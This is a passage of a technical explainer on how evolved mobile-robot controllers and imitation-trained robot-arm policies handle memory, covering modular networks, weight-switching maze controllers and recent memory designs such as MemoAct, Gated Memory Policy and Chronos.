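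The networks had seven inputs, one per sensor, and four outputs. Two set the speeds of the wheels, and the other two triggered fixed procedures for picking up and releasing an object. In the plain network, each output depended on a weighted sum of the seven inputs plus a constant, so the network had 4 × 8 = 32 adjustable numbers.

In the modular network, two modules competed for each output. Each module had a motor unit, which computed a value for the output, and a selector unit, which computed the module's strength in the competition. Both units received all seven sensor readings. Every tenth of a second, the module with the higher selector value took control of the output. The eight modules had 16 adjustable numbers each, or 128 in total.

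A genetic algorithm set these numbers in simulation, using populations of 100 networks. Each network controlled a robot for 15 trials of up to 200 actions. It earned points mainly for dropping cylinders outside the arena, and fewer for picking them up. The algorithm then made five copies of each of the 20 best networks, randomly changing about 1% of the bits that encoded their weights.

At first, the evolved robots did not avoid other cylinders while carrying one, because this situation rarely arose during training. Nolfi tried penalizing this mistake, but got much better results by having the simulator place a new cylinder in front of the robot after each pick-up.

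### Modules that evolved by duplication

*Duplication of modules facilitates the evolution of functional specialization* (Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues, 2000) compared the plain network with two modular ones on the same task. The "hardwired" network had two modules for every output from the start, with unrelated random weights. The duplication-based network began with one module per output. A mutation could add an identical copy of a module, and later mutations could make the two copies different. The researchers ran each design ten times, for 1,000 generations each time.

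| | Plain | Hardwired modules | Duplicated modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable numbers in use | 32 | 128 | 32 at first, up to 128 later |
| Final performance | lowest | higher | as high as hardwired, at the highest duplication rate |
| Runs in which modules clearly specialised | not applicable | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Calabretta and colleagues measured specialisation by testing whether the choice of modules depended on the robot's current job, either finding and lifting a cylinder or carrying it to a wall and releasing it. All ten duplication-based networks showed a clear link between module choice and job. Five of the hardwired networks also did, but the link was very strong in only two of them.

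The highest duplication rate was 0.04% per module each time a network reproduced. At the start, that rate produced about one duplicate in the whole population every six generations. At 0.02%, the duplication-based networks did no better than the plain ones.

This suggests that the extra modules caused the improvement, but each duplicate also added connections. Calabretta and colleagues acknowledge that the plain network had fewer units and connections than the modular networks, so their comparison does not separate the effect of modules from that of a larger network.

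Nolfi had compared the hardwired design with four others, including a recurrent network with two feedback units. When he moved the best network from each run to a real robot, seven of the ten hardwired modular networks cleared all five cylinders without a mistake, compared with only one or two networks of each other design. The recurrent network's memory gave it no visible advantage. All four alternatives were at most half the size of the modular network, so this comparison has the same weakness.

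### Why competing modules add no memory

A controller that switches between modules may seem to keep track of what the robot is doing. But these selectors receive only the current sensor readings. Let v stand for the six infrared readings, and let g be 1 if the gripper holds an object and 0 if it is empty. If m₁ and m₂ are the values from the two motor units for an output, and s₁ and s₂ are the selector values, the output is

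u(v, g) = m₁(v, g) if s₁(v, g) > s₂(v, g), and m₂(v, g) otherwise

Everything on the right depends only on v and g, so the four outputs form a memoryless policy π(v, g). Nolfi could chart such a controller almost completely by working out its response to 14,400 situations, which covered 180 directions and 20 distances for a nearby wall or cylinder, with the gripper empty or full. Charting a controller with memory would also have required covering every possible memory state.

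Now let v be the infrared reading for a cylinder straight ahead. The task requires

with the gripper sensor: π(v, 0) = approach and π(v, 1) = avoid

without the gripper sensor: π(v) = approach and π(v) = avoid

A function of v can satisfy the first line but not the second. Adding more modules, or selectors that choose between other selectors, would not help, because the combination would still be a function of v. Without the gripper sensor, such modules can do the task reliably only if a selector can hold its setting after the reading changes.

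### The gripper as a memory

The robot's gripper serves as an external memory that stores the missing bit. It changes from empty to full when the robot picks up a cylinder and stays full until the robot releases the cylinder. The cart in the load-unload problem lacked such a memory because it could not sense its load.

The gripper sensor is also more reliable than a stored record of the last pick-up. If the robot fails to grasp a cylinder or drops it on the way, the sensor shows an empty gripper, but the record would stay wrong until something corrected it. However, the gripper can store only whether it is holding an object. If the robot had to stop after delivering three cylinders, it could not use the gripper to keep count, because the gripper is empty after every delivery.

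A robot can also use its own position as a memory. Pezzulo and Nolfi (2019), in *Making the Environment an Informative Place*, describe a simulated robot that drives up a corridor and must turn left or right at each of two junctions to reach food. Halfway up the corridor, two green beacons indicate which of four places has the food. The robot cannot see the beacons from the junctions, and its network has no feedback.

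The evolved robots solved the problem by moving to a particular side of the corridor when they saw the beacons, then keeping their position and heading relative to the walls. Their sensor readings at a junction therefore depended on where the food was, and they usually turned the correct way. A memoryless robot on the figure eight could in principle do something similar by driving closer to one wall of the shared corridor after a left loop and to the other after a right loop.

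This kind of memory is easy to disturb. If someone moves a robot without internal memory to the position that goes with another food location, the robot gets the sensor readings for that location and turns accordingly. Pezzulo and Nolfi report that robots with recurrent networks also used their position in the corridor, but combined it with internal memory. These robots usually recovered when the experimenters shifted them sideways shortly before a junction.

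*Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) describes a more general version of this ability, in which a memoryless robot moves so that it gets unambiguous sensor readings. A trash-collecting robot without a gripper sensor would have little opportunity to do this, because the cylinders are in random places and its infrared sensors detect nothing on open floor, whatever it did before.

### What the modules contribute

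Modules can still make a memoryless policy easier to find. In the plain network, the total that determines a wheel's speed is

w · v + c g + b

where w holds the weights of the infrared sensors, c is the weight of the gripper sensor and b is a constant. Picking up a cylinder adds c to this total, whatever the robot sees. If a wheel turns faster in front of a cylinder than in front of a wall when the gripper is empty, it therefore cannot turn more slowly in front of the cylinder than in front of the wall when the gripper is full. The plain network might get round this by turning one way to avoid walls and the other way to avoid cylinders, but it has fewer ways to solve the task. Two modules can have different infrared weights, so they can reverse the wheel's response.

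A hidden layer would also remove this restriction. Olsen and Fowles (2003), in *Giving Nolfi a Fair Fight*, point out that the modular network is a special case of a multilayer network. A large enough multilayer network could therefore behave the same way, but evolution might take longer to find the right weights.

Olsen and Fowles tested this with networks of similar size. The modular network had 128 adjustable numbers, a network with one hidden layer had 124, and a recurrent network had 116. Even with random weights, some modular networks followed walls or avoided obstacles, which gave the genetic algorithm useful behaviour to build on. The modular network soon evolved a working strategy, while the network with a hidden layer still mostly drove forward and grabbed whatever it ran into after about 75 generations. Size alone does not seem to explain why the modular network learned faster.

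The recurrent network ended with the highest scores, but this is weak evidence that memory would help a real robot. A software fault cut the experiment short after about 75 generations, and the researchers had to restart the recurrent network's run after a crash. The network also exploited the simulator's unrealistic gripper, which opened and closed instantly. By rapidly grabbing and releasing cylinders, the robot could push several ahead of it at once.

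Modules can also reduce interference between behaviours. If the same weight affects the robot with an empty gripper and with a full one, a mutation that improves one behaviour may spoil the other. Calabretta and colleagues found an example when they traced the ancestors of one successful network. Its left-wheel module duplicated in generation 329, after the other three had already done so. The changes that followed were:

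- **Generation 330:** Two mutations changed one copy's selector. The copies now almost always took turns according to whether the robot was carrying something, but its behaviour stayed the same because their motor units were identical. Both selectors still gave the gripper sensor the same weight, so the switching must have depended on infrared readings that differed between the two jobs.
- **Generation 331:** One weight in the second copy's motor unit rose from 4.04 to 4.67, and the robot's performance improved. Restoring the old value made performance worse, and so did giving the new value to both copies. The robot needed a different value for each job.
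- **Generation 332:** Two more mutations in the second copy's selector made the switching exact.

The published weights show why the switching became exact. Let p and q be the readings of the third and fourth infrared sensors, which range from 0 to 1. In generation 332, the second selector's total minus the first's was approximately

0.1p − 5.3q + 10.1g − 0.3

The infrared readings can no longer affect which copy controls the wheel. When the gripper is empty, g is 0 and the difference is at most −0.2, so the first copy always controls it. When the gripper is full, g is 1 and the difference is at least 4.5, so the second copy always controls it.

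This specialisation did not make the duplication-based networks better than the hardwired ones. Calabretta and colleagues suggest that this was because the hardwired networks already performed close to the best possible level. In one of the most successful hardwired networks that Nolfi examined, only the right wheel used both of its modules. The choice between them depended mainly on the direction and distance of the nearest object, and both modules were active while the robot looked for cylinders and while it carried them.

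Nolfi had also tried assigning the modules by hand, with one set for an empty gripper and another for a full one. This was one of the designs that rarely succeeded on the real robot, even though the left wheel's modules later evolved the same division of work. Nolfi's explanation is that most situations require the same movement whether the gripper is empty or full, so two separate sets of modules must each learn it. Duplication avoids this because both copies start with everything the original module had acquired.

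## Maze robots that switch from one sensor-to-motor mapping to another

The selectors in the trash-collecting robot could not keep a setting after the sensor reading changed. In 2002, Ziemke and Thieme evolved controllers that could, and tested them on delayed response tasks, which psychologists use to study short-term memory. In these tasks, the right action depends on a signal that appeared earlier and has since disappeared.

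In the simplest version, known as the road sign problem, a robot drives up a corridor and passes a light on its left or right. It then reaches a T-junction, where it can no longer sense the light but has to turn to the side where the light was.

### Six mazes

Ziemke and Thieme used this maze and five variations:

| Maze | Position of the lights | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | one light before a single junction | towards the light's side |
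| S2 | as in S1 | away from the light's side |
| R1 | one light before each of two junctions | towards each light's side |
| R2 | as in R1 | towards the first light's side, away from the second's |
| M1 | two lights before the first of two junctions | towards the first light's side, then towards the second's |
| M2 | as in M1 | towards the first light's side, then away from the second's |

In the mazes with two junctions, a left turn at the first one led directly to the goal. The robot reached the second junction only if it turned right at the first.

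In R2, a light on the left calls for a left turn at the first junction and a right turn at the second. The robot therefore has to remember both which side the last light was on and whether it has already passed the first junction.

### A network that rewrites its own connections

The controller has two parts. One maps sensor readings to motor speeds through a single layer of weights, and the other can replace all of those weights at once. Ziemke developed this design from an earlier network by Pollack.

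Let x(t) list the ten sensor readings at time step t, followed by a constant 1. The mapping produces two motor outputs, o(t), and the activities of two state units, s(t):

o(t) = f( Wₒ(t) x(t) )

s(t) = f( Wₛ(t) x(t) )

Wₒ and Wₛ hold the current weights, and f keeps every result between 0 and 1. A decision unit then computes its own activity from the state units:

d(t) = f( D · (s(t), 1) )

If d(t) is below 0.5, the weights stay as they are. If it is 0.5 or more, the second part of the network writes new ones:

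Wₒ(t + 1) = Vₒ · (s(t), 1)

Wₛ(t + 1) = Vₛ · (s(t), 1)

D, Vₒ and Vₛ are fixed once evolution has finished. Each weight in the mapping is therefore v₀ + v₁s₁ + v₂s₂, where v₀, v₁ and v₂ are its own evolved numbers. The mapping has 44 weights, so evolution sets 132 numbers for them, three for the decision unit and two starting values for the state units.

Suppose the constant in the left motor's total has v₀ = 2, v₁ = −3 and v₂ = 0, and both state units are at 0 when the weights are first written. The constant is then 2. When the robot passes a light on its right, s₁ rises to 1, the decision unit switches, and the constant becomes 2 − 3 = −1. Once the light is out of range, s₁ falls back to 0 and the decision unit falls below 0.5, so the constant stays at −1. If the other terms in the total cancel out at the junction, the motor output there is f(−1) = 0.27, compared with f(2) = 0.88 if there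 had been no light. The same sensor reading now makes the left wheel turn more slowly, which steers the robot left.

Unlike an ordinary recurrent network, this one does not need any unit to stay active during the delay. Between switches, the robot follows a memoryless policy, and its only memory is which policy it is using. The weights correspond to the memory state of a finite-state controller, and the decision unit determines when that state changes. However, the state units can take any value between 0 and 1, so the number of possible settings is not fixed in advance.

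A switch also replaces Wₛ, the weights that feed the state units, so the robot may switch in response to a light under one setting and ignore the same light under another. This ability is useful in R2.

A held setting can last for any number of time steps, so the robot's memory does not depend on the length of the delay. *Mobile Robot Learning of Delayed Response Tasks Through Event Extraction* (Linåker and Jacobsson, 2001) describes another way to achieve this. The robot's program sorted sensor readings into classes and updated its top level only when the class changed, so a long drive down a uniform corridor did not affect the memory.

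### How the evolved robots solved the mazes

Ziemke and Thieme used a simulated Khepera robot with eight proximity sensors and two light sensors. The simulator added random errors of up to 10% to the distance readings and motor speeds. The robot's starting position and angle also varied, as did the positions of the lights.

For each maze, a genetic algorithm ran for 1,000 generations of 100 networks. Each network drove the robot through up to 20 situations, and its score was the number it solved. The test ended early if the robot touched a wall, entered a dead end or took more than 400 time steps to reach the goal. The algorithm kept the best network unchanged and filled the rest of the next generation with mutated copies of networks from the top 20.

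Evolution produced networks that reached the goal reliably in all six mazes. Ziemke and Thieme describe one representative solution for each maze, so other runs may have found different ones. They do not give success rates.

In S1, the robot never switched mappings. If the light was on the left, it followed the left wall round the corner to the goal. Otherwise it drove on to the far wall of the junction and turned right. Its position relative to the walls distinguished the two cases, so a memoryless policy could solve the maze.

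In S2, the initial mapping drove the robot straight to the far wall and then turned it right, which was correct after a light on the left. A light on the right triggered a switch to a mapping in which the left motor's constant was negative instead of positive, so the robot followed the left wall and turned left. The decision unit then stayed active all the way to the goal. Since its activity depends only on the state units, they must have stayed active too. So in this maze the robot did have lasting activity during the delay, and the network was rewriting its weights at every step.

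In R2, the robot used up to four mappings. If the first light was on the left, it kept the initial mapping and turned left to the goal. If the first light was on the right, it switched to a second mapping that turned it right at the first junction. When it met a wall there, it switched to a third. Meeting the wall changed how the network responded to the next light. A light on the left, which had caused no switch under the initial mapping, now made the robot switch to a fourth mapping.

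M2 is the hardest of the mazes, because the robot passes both lights before it makes its first turn. Even so, one switch per run was enough:

| Lights | Correct turns | What triggered the switch | Mapping after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | left | a wall | follow the left wall |
| left, right | left | a wall | follow the left wall |
| right, left | right, right | a wall together with the first light | drive straight, turn right at walls |
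| right, right | right, left | a wall at the first junction | follow the left wall |

When the first light was on the left, the robot turned round and drove back towards the closed end of the corridor. The wall there activated a front sensor, which triggered the switch. When only the second light was on the left, the robot also turned round, and this brought the first light back into range. Sensing that light and a wall at the same time produced a different mapping, so the robot did not have to remember the first light. When both lights were on the right, it drove on and turned right at the first junction before switching.

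### Whether the setting represents the light

Ziemke and Thieme argue that this kind of memory does not represent the past in the traditional sense, in which something inside the controller stands for the original signal. In three of the four M2 cases, a wall rather than a light triggered the switch, and the same mapping followed three different combinations of lights. Ziemke and Thieme therefore describe the weights as "anticipating future behavior rather than representing the past".

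The trigger is weak evidence for this. In the first two cases, the robot faced the wall only because a light on the left had made it turn round, so the light still caused the switch, through the robot's own movement.

The weights also match the lights more closely than the argument suggests. As the robot approaches the first junction, someone could tell from its weights which of three cases had occurred. It has the left-wall mapping if the first light was on the left, the right-turning mapping if the lights were on the right and then the left, and the initial mapping if both were on the right. The robot also uses the left-wall mapping after two lights on the right, but only once it has reached the junction.

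The weights do not distinguish "left, left" from "left, right", but the robot does not need them to, because it turns left to the goal in both cases. Any controller with the smallest sufficient memory would group these histories together. Since the lights determine the correct turns, a memory that reliably predicts the turns must also carry information about the lights. The facts about M2 therefore fit both descriptions. Ziemke and Thieme's case is stronger against the narrower idea that the network stores a copy of each signal and reads it at the junction.

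Part of the memory may also have been outside the network. In M1, a light on the left made the robot switch to a mapping that took it diagonally across the corridor. The angle at which it met the far wall depended on whether it had started to veer at the first light or the second, and this angle affected its turn. The weights recorded that there had been a light on the left, and the robot's position and heading recorded which light it was.

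In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) separated these two kinds of memory by moving the robot. They used the maze with two beacons and four destinations that Pezzulo and Nolfi later described, and compared a memoryless network with two that had internal memory. One kept part of its units' previous activity, and the other also had feedback between its units.

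| Best network of each kind | Correct destination | Still correct after being moved |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 71.7% | almost never |
| Units that keep some activity | 92.8% | almost never |
| The same with feedback between units | 96.3% | 60% |

For the test, Carvalho and Nolfi moved each robot to a position and heading that normally led to a different destination. The first two robots then went to that other destination in 98% of cases. So the second robot's position determined where it went, even though it had internal memory and performed well. They found that it used its memory mainly to steer more accurately. Only the robot with feedback often returned to its original course, and its memory was brief. When they held it in place for one second after moving it, it recovered in 20% of cases, and after three seconds it never did.

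Preventing robots from using their position as a memory did not lead to better internal memory. When Carvalho and Nolfi narrowed the corridors to 29 centimetres, for a robot 17 centimetres wide, most evolved robots learned to reach only one of the four destinations. Randomly shifting the robots in half of their trials during evolution worked much better. The best robot from those runs usually recovered even after being held for three seconds.

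Neuroscientists have a related disagreement about whether short-term memory depends on continued firing or on temporary changes in the connections between neurons. Ziemke and Thieme noted in 2002 that most evidence favoured firing, but that changes in connections were harder to measure. Grover and Heintschel (2026), in *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, describe a model by Mongillo and Tsodyks in which connections strengthen as neurons fire and stay stronger for tens of seconds. Earlier items in a sequence have stronger connections, so the strengths also record the order. The model is not based on specific recordings from neurons. In support of the firing view, *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* reports that errors are more likely in trials with less sustained firing. The robot network is at most a loose analogy for either view, since it replaces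 all its weights in one step and they do not fade.

### Switching between separately evolved behaviours

In Ziemke and Thieme's network, evolution had to find the mappings and the rule for switching at the same time. In 2012, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen divided this work into stages in *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*. They first evolved small networks for simple behaviours, then evolved another network to choose among them.

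The robot was an e-puck, a wheeled robot 7.5 centimetres across. It had to leave a room with obstacles, find a teammate in one of four branches of a two-by-two-metre maze, and lead it back to the room. Two flashing lights in the maze's entrance corridor showed which way to turn at the first and second junctions.

The controller had three levels:

- At the top, a network chose between leaving the room, solving the maze and returning.
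- For the maze and for the way back, a second-level network chose between following a wall, turning left and turning right. A single network handled leaving the room.
- At the bottom, each of the three simple behaviours had its own network, which set the wheel speeds.

Every tenth of a second, each active selector handed control to the behaviour with the highest output. These selectors could remember, because they were recurrent networks. Each hidden unit had a value H that changed according to

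τ dH/dt = −H + input

where the input came from the sensors and the other hidden units. A larger τ makes the value change more slowly. The largest that Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen (2015), in *Evolution of Hybrid Robotic Controllers for Complex Tasks*, allowed was 32, and their program advanced the equation in steps of 0.2. If it took one step per control cycle, the slowest unit would lose half its value in about 11 seconds without input. Feedback between units could make a memory last longer.

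The memory of the lights had to be in the network that solved the maze, because the light inputs stayed on for only 1.5 seconds after a flash and the networks for turning and following walls did not receive them. Whenever a selector stopped using a behaviour, the program reset that behaviour's network to its starting state. If the top network switched away from "solve the maze" halfway through, even for a moment, the reset erased the robot's memory of the lights.

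Duarte and colleagues evolved the top network by rewarding it for choosing the right behaviour for the current stage, so it did not have to discover the stages from success or failure alone. One of its inputs showed whether the teammate was within 15 centimetres. Because the teammate followed the robot once they had met, this input could stay on throughout the journey back. Like the gripper sensor on the trash-collecting robot, it gave different readings in two stages that would otherwise have looked alike.

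In simulation, a single network controlling the wheels solved the maze in 40% of trials on average across ten evolutionary runs, and the best network solved it in 83%. With a network choosing among the three simple behaviours, the average was 93% and the best was 99.5%. Both designs had ten hidden units in the network that received the light signals, so greater memory capacity is unlikely to explain the difference. The selector did not have to learn how to steer, and its behaviours had already evolved separately.

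For the complete rescue task, the best controller succeeded in 93% of simulated trials. On the real robot it succeeded in 22 of 24 trials, and both failures happened on the way back. In these trials the researchers left out the teammate and switched on its signal by remote control when the robot reached the right branch.

In the 2015 experiments, a real robot again succeeded in 22 of 24 trials. This time, one failure was a wrong turn at the maze's second junction. In simulation, a single network evolved for the whole task left the room in 92% of trials but completed the task in only 17% on average. The best layered controller completed 94%, but three of the ten evolutionary runs never produced a controller that could do all three stages.

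*Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, by Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, describes another version, in which a programmer wrote the three simple behaviours by hand. A 90-degree turn took about 40 control cycles, during which the selector ignored its network's outputs. This lock is itself a held setting, since the robot completes the turn regardless of its sensor readings.

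| | Selector with hand-written behaviours | Single network controlling the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 30 runs, simulated | 87% | 42% |
| Best five networks, simulated | 98% | 79% |
| Same five networks, real robot | 95% | 81% |

Learning to use the lights remained difficult. The selectors had ready-made behaviours for driving, but they still had to learn what to remember. Some drove through the maze without trouble but did not use the lights to choose their turns. When Duarte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 generations instead of 1,000, the average fell to 50%, and they saw the same fault.

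Their selectors also learned to respond to the passing of time. In another task, a robot had to clean up spots of dust that kept appearing in two rooms. If it had sensed no dust for a while, the top network sent it to the other room, which required some record of recent readings. This rule sometimes failed. In one real trial, all the dust was in the second room. The robot found that room but missed a cluster of spots in a part it had not visited for some time, then went back to the room with no dust. It cleaned only 13 spots in five minutes.

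## Robot arms that learn what to remember

The maze robots learned what to remember over hundreds of generations of trial and error, but robot arms usually learn by imitation. A person or a program steers the arm through a task, often about 50 times, and training adjusts a neural network until it reproduces the demonstrated actions. Many vision-language-action models receive only the current image, the joint positions and the instruction, so they are memoryless policies.

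In *MemoAct* (Tan, Li and Jing, 2026), an arm holding a hammer has to tap a red square, then a blue square, then the red square again, and stop. The scene at the red square looks the same on both visits, so the image does not show whether the arm should go on to blue or stop. The soil task from ReCAT, in which the arm has to stop after two scoops, poses the same problem.

### Why imitation averages over ambiguous moments

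Suppose the blue square is 10 centimetres from the red one and the network predicts how far to move towards it. In every demonstration, the right answer is 10 after the first red tap and 0 after the second. The network has to give one number x for both moments, and training minimises the average squared error:

½(10 − x)² + ½(0 − x)²

This is smallest at x = 5. The hammer would move halfway to the blue square, which no demonstrator ever did.

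Many newer policies avoid this average by using diffusion or flow matching, which turn random numbers into a sequence of actions over several steps. Different random numbers can lead to different actions, so the policy can reproduce both demonstrated moves. But it still has no information about which one is due. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memoryless policy as having to "either guess or collapse to a mean behavior". Without memory, the policy can get both choices right at most a quarter of the time, as at the crossing of the figure eight. In Tan and colleagues' simulation, two standard policies without history succeeded in 17.3% and 13.7% of trials.

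A diffusion policy can also settle on a middle value. In *Gated Memory Policy*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a real arm slide an object so that it stopped between two lines. The right speed was 1.4 metres per second on a slippery surface and 2.2 on a rough one, and the arm had three tries to find out which surface it was on. Without history, it always used 1.8 and failed in 95% of episodes. This is the average of the two correct speeds, but the arm may have been copying the demonstrations, which used 1.8 for every first try.

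Waiting causes a different failure. In another of their tasks, the demonstrations show the arm holding a cube in the air for two seconds before putting it down. At most moments during the pause, the demonstrated next action is to keep waiting, so the arm without history waited until its time ran out.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of aliasing with two versions of one task on a real two-armed robot. One arm had to swap two identical T-shaped objects before the other pressed a button. In the first version, the swapping arm's position afterward showed that the swap was done. In the second, that arm returned to its starting position, so the scene looked much as it had at the beginning. The memoryless model π0.5, which has over three billion parameters, succeeded in 14 of 50 trials of the first version and none of the second. Chronos, which has a memory and about a tenth as many parameters,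 succeeded in 48 trials of the first and 49 of the second. The arm's position had served as an external memory for π0.5 in the first version, but its low score there shows that it also had trouble with the movements themselves.

### Why more past frames are not enough

Giving the network the last few seconds of images as well as the current one helps only if those images go back far enough to include the event that matters. Vanjani and colleagues extended a model called X-VLA with eight past images, taken ten control steps apart. At 15 steps per second, these images cover about five seconds, but one scoop of soil takes about eight seconds. The arm scooped at least once in 19 of 20 trials and continued past two scoops in 17.

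A longer window requires more computation. Most of these networks are transformers, which use self-attention to compare every item in their input with every other, so doubling the history quadruples the number of comparisons.

Long histories can also make the arm worse at tasks that need no memory. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. First, the input grows while the number of demonstrations stays the same, so the network can more easily learn coincidences in the training data. Second, a few unfamiliar frames can make the whole input unlike anything in training. If the arm makes a small mistake, the frames that show it stay in the input until newer frames replace them.

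On three simulated tasks from RoboMimic, a set in which the current observation is enough to choose the next action, a diffusion policy with 120 steps of history did much worse than the same policy with 16 steps or none. On the real sliding task, a policy that received its past positions as well as past images jittered so badly that it never succeeded. A policy that received only past images learned to change speed after the first try but could not hold the new speed, and it succeeded in 20% of episodes.

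Long histories do not always hurt performance. In one simulated task, the bins changed colour, and an arm then had to return a cube to the bin that now had the colour of the cube's original bin. The policy with 120 steps of history succeeded every time, while the policy with 16 steps put the cube in a random bin.

### Consulting the past only when it helps

Gated Memory Policy keeps a long history but reads it only at some moments. It stores recent actions and one image for each short stretch of movement. To read this store, the network computes a query from the present situation and gives each stored item a weight according to how well it matches. The result r is a weighted average of the items. If z is what the network has computed from the present, the next layer receives

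z + μ r

where the gate μ is either 0 or 1. When μ is 0, the program skips the reading step, which also saves time. When it is 1, the work grows only in proportion to the length of the history, because the program compares the present with each stored item but not the stored items with one another.

Training the gate together with the rest of the network did not work well. More history almost always lowers the error on the training data, so the gate tended to stay open. A penalty for opening it either had too little effect or closed it when the arm needed its memory. Gao and colleagues therefore trained the gate separately:

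1. They trained one policy that never reads the history and one that always does.
2. They compared the two on demonstrations that neither had seen. If the error without history was more than ten times the error with it, they labelled that moment as needing memory.
3. They trained the gate to predict these labels from the current image and joint positions.
4. They fixed the gate and trained the final policy on all the demonstrations.

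The gate has no memory and doesn't need one, because it only has to detect when a moment is ambiguous. A shovel over a pot is equally ambiguous after one scoop and after two. The robot then uses the stored history to tell the two cases apart.

In the bin task, the gate was closed 73% of the time. At step 80, when the arm was about to put the cube down, the network gave the most weight to step 48, when the bins' colours first appeared, although nobody had marked that step as important. The network added random errors to the stored actions during training and use, so it would rely less on their exact values.

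The reported gain of 30.1% is an average improvement in success rate on MemMimic, a set of simulated and real tasks that the same researchers designed. They compared Gated Memory Policy with policies that receive a long history directly, mainly the diffusion policy with 120 past steps and a variant that also learns to reproduce its past actions. The figure therefore does not show the gain over an arm with no memory. The policies also used different lengths of history in some tasks. For example, when the arm had to push a cube with unknown friction, Gated Memory Policy used 240 past steps, while the two long-history policies used 120 because they performed worse with more.

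On five tasks from another set, MIKASA-Robo, it scored 26.6% higher than MemoryVLA, a model with a bank of stored observations, whose scores came from earlier publications. On the RoboMimic tasks, where long histories hurt performance, it did about as well as the policy without history.

In a version of the bin task with delays of up to ten minutes, the policy kept 6,000 images and succeeded in 99% of trials. It still cannot use anything older than its window. Preparing the gate for the cube-pushing task took about 16 hours of computing, in addition to 31 hours for the final policy, and some tasks did not need a gate. Gao and colleagues recommend training without one first and adding it only if the policy shows signs of overfitting.

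### Keeping recent and distant events in separate stores

MemoAct has a fixed amount of storage and treats recent and distant events differently. Tan and colleagues took the idea from the Atkinson–Shiffrin model, a theory of human memory that separates sensory, short-term and long-term stores.

The network first compresses the current image and joint positions into a single vector, a list of numbers. This goes into a short-term store with room for six. When the store is full, a small transformer summarises the three oldest vectors in one new vector and moves it to a long-term store with room for eight. When that is full too, the program finds the two neighbouring vectors that are most alike and replaces them with their average:

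lᵢ ← ½(lᵢ + lᵢ₊₁)

Only neighbouring summaries can merge. In the hammer task, the summaries of the two red taps therefore stay separate, however similar they are, as long as a summary of the blue tap remains between them.

To choose an action, the network reads both stores and mixes the result m with the current vector c:

α m + (1 − α) c

It recomputes the weights α at each step, so memory can have more influence at some steps than at others. Unlike the gate in Gated Memory Policy, α can take any value between 0 and 1.

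To test the stores, Tan and colleagues kept the rest of the policy and replaced only its memory. They then watched the recordings to separate trials that failed because of a wrong order from those that failed because of clumsy movement. The results for the hammer task were:

| Memory | Wrong order | Clumsy movement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent frames, oldest dropped first | 18.0% | 6.7% | 75.3% |
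| Similar neighbours merged, no short-term store | 52.7% | 2.0% | 45.3% |
| Fixed window read by a transformer | 5.3% | 8.7% | 86.0% |
| MemoAct's two stores | 0.0% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Merging alone did badly here because it blurred the details of recent steps, and the arm often skipped the first red tap. MemoAct never got the order wrong, but it missed more often with the hammer, so its success rate was no higher than the fixed window's.

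MemoAct's advantage came from tasks that required the arm to recall the starting scene much later. On two of these, MemoAct succeeded in every trial, while the fixed window succeeded in 58.7% and 54.7%. Over all six simulated tasks, which Tan and colleagues designed for the purpose, MemoAct averaged 94.5% and the best alternative, the version that only merges, averaged 75.4%. The two versions differed only in their memory, so this gap is good evidence that the added short-term store and the summaries helped.

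Shrinking either store from six or eight places to two lowered the average to 64%. Shrinking the short-term store hurt performance most in the hammer task, while shrinking the long-term store mainly affected tasks that depended on the starting scene.

In 80 trials on a real arm, 20 for each of four tasks, MemoAct succeeded 62 times (77.5%), compared with 53 times (66.25%) for the version that only merges. Chance could produce a difference of this size.

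### A running summary of the whole history

Chronos and ReCAT update a running summary at every control step, as the recurrent networks on mobile robots did. Both use a newer kind of recurrence called a state-space model. In Chronos, the network combines the current camera data and joint positions into one vector x(t). It then updates its memory h and computes an output y:

h(t) = A(t) h(t − 1) + B(t) x(t)

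y(t) = C(t) h(t) + D x(t)

The network computes A(t), B(t) and C(t) from the current input, so it can hold a value in memory through a long movement and replace it when something important happens. A(t) = exp(Δ(t) A), where A is fixed after training and Δ(t) changes from step to step. Suppose A is −1 for one part of the memory. That part keeps 99.9% of its value for the next step if Δ(t) is 0.001, but only 5% if Δ(t) is 3.

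This design also makes long delays easier to learn, because training corrections shrink less on their way back to early steps. Each step multiplies the old memory only by A(t), which can stay close to 1. If A(t) is 0.999 at every step, 37% of the correction is left after 1,000 steps.

Zhou and colleagues train on each whole demonstration, so a mistake near the end can change what the network stores near the beginning. To save computer memory in their real-robot experiments, they leave the large image-processing network unchanged and train only the parts that use its output. The action generator receives y(t) and x(t), drafts a sequence of actions, and refines it by predicting accelerations, which makes the motion smoother.

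On seven simulated tasks from RMBench, a set of two-armed tasks that depend on earlier events, Chronos averaged 73.6%. The memoryless π0.5 averaged 11.2%, and Mem-0, a much larger model with a memory, averaged 50.8%. Zhou and colleagues took the π0.5 and Mem-0 scores from earlier reports. Chronos received three-dimensional point measurements on these tasks and had its own action generator, so the gap does not measure the effect of its memory alone.

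In the experiments with a real two-armed robot, Chronos and π0.5 learned from the same single camera. On the three tasks that needed memory, Chronos succeeded in 108 of 150 trials and π0.5 in none. Most of Chronos's failures came from a task in which the robot covers three coloured blocks and then uncovers them in a set order. Chronos succeeded in 10 of 50 trials (20%) on this task, compared with 96% on a similar task in simulation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to the simpler image processing on the real robot, which often linked a colour to the wrong place.

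Vanjani and colleagues used a similar recurrence in ReCAT but gave the memory and the current image separate routes to the action generator. An encoder turns the images, instruction and joint positions into one vector z(t) of 768 numbers. This vector goes straight to the action generator and also updates the memory, which returns a second vector m(t). The generator has four stages, and each reads z(t) first and then m(t). The generator plans 16 actions, and the robot carries out four before the generator plans again.

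The memory has six layers. Five keep a state of fixed size. The other uses attention to retrieve information from earlier steps, and it stores one vector per step. Its storage therefore grows during a trial, but takes far less space than storing images would.

When the researchers let only the last two stages read the memory, the average success rate on their three real tasks fell from 66.7% to 38.3%, and the arm never picked up the shovel. With no memory, the arm failed every trial of all three tasks.

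### What adding and overwriting do to a count

ReCAT's recurrent layers can use different rules for storing new information. The standard version, Mamba-2, adds to what is already there:

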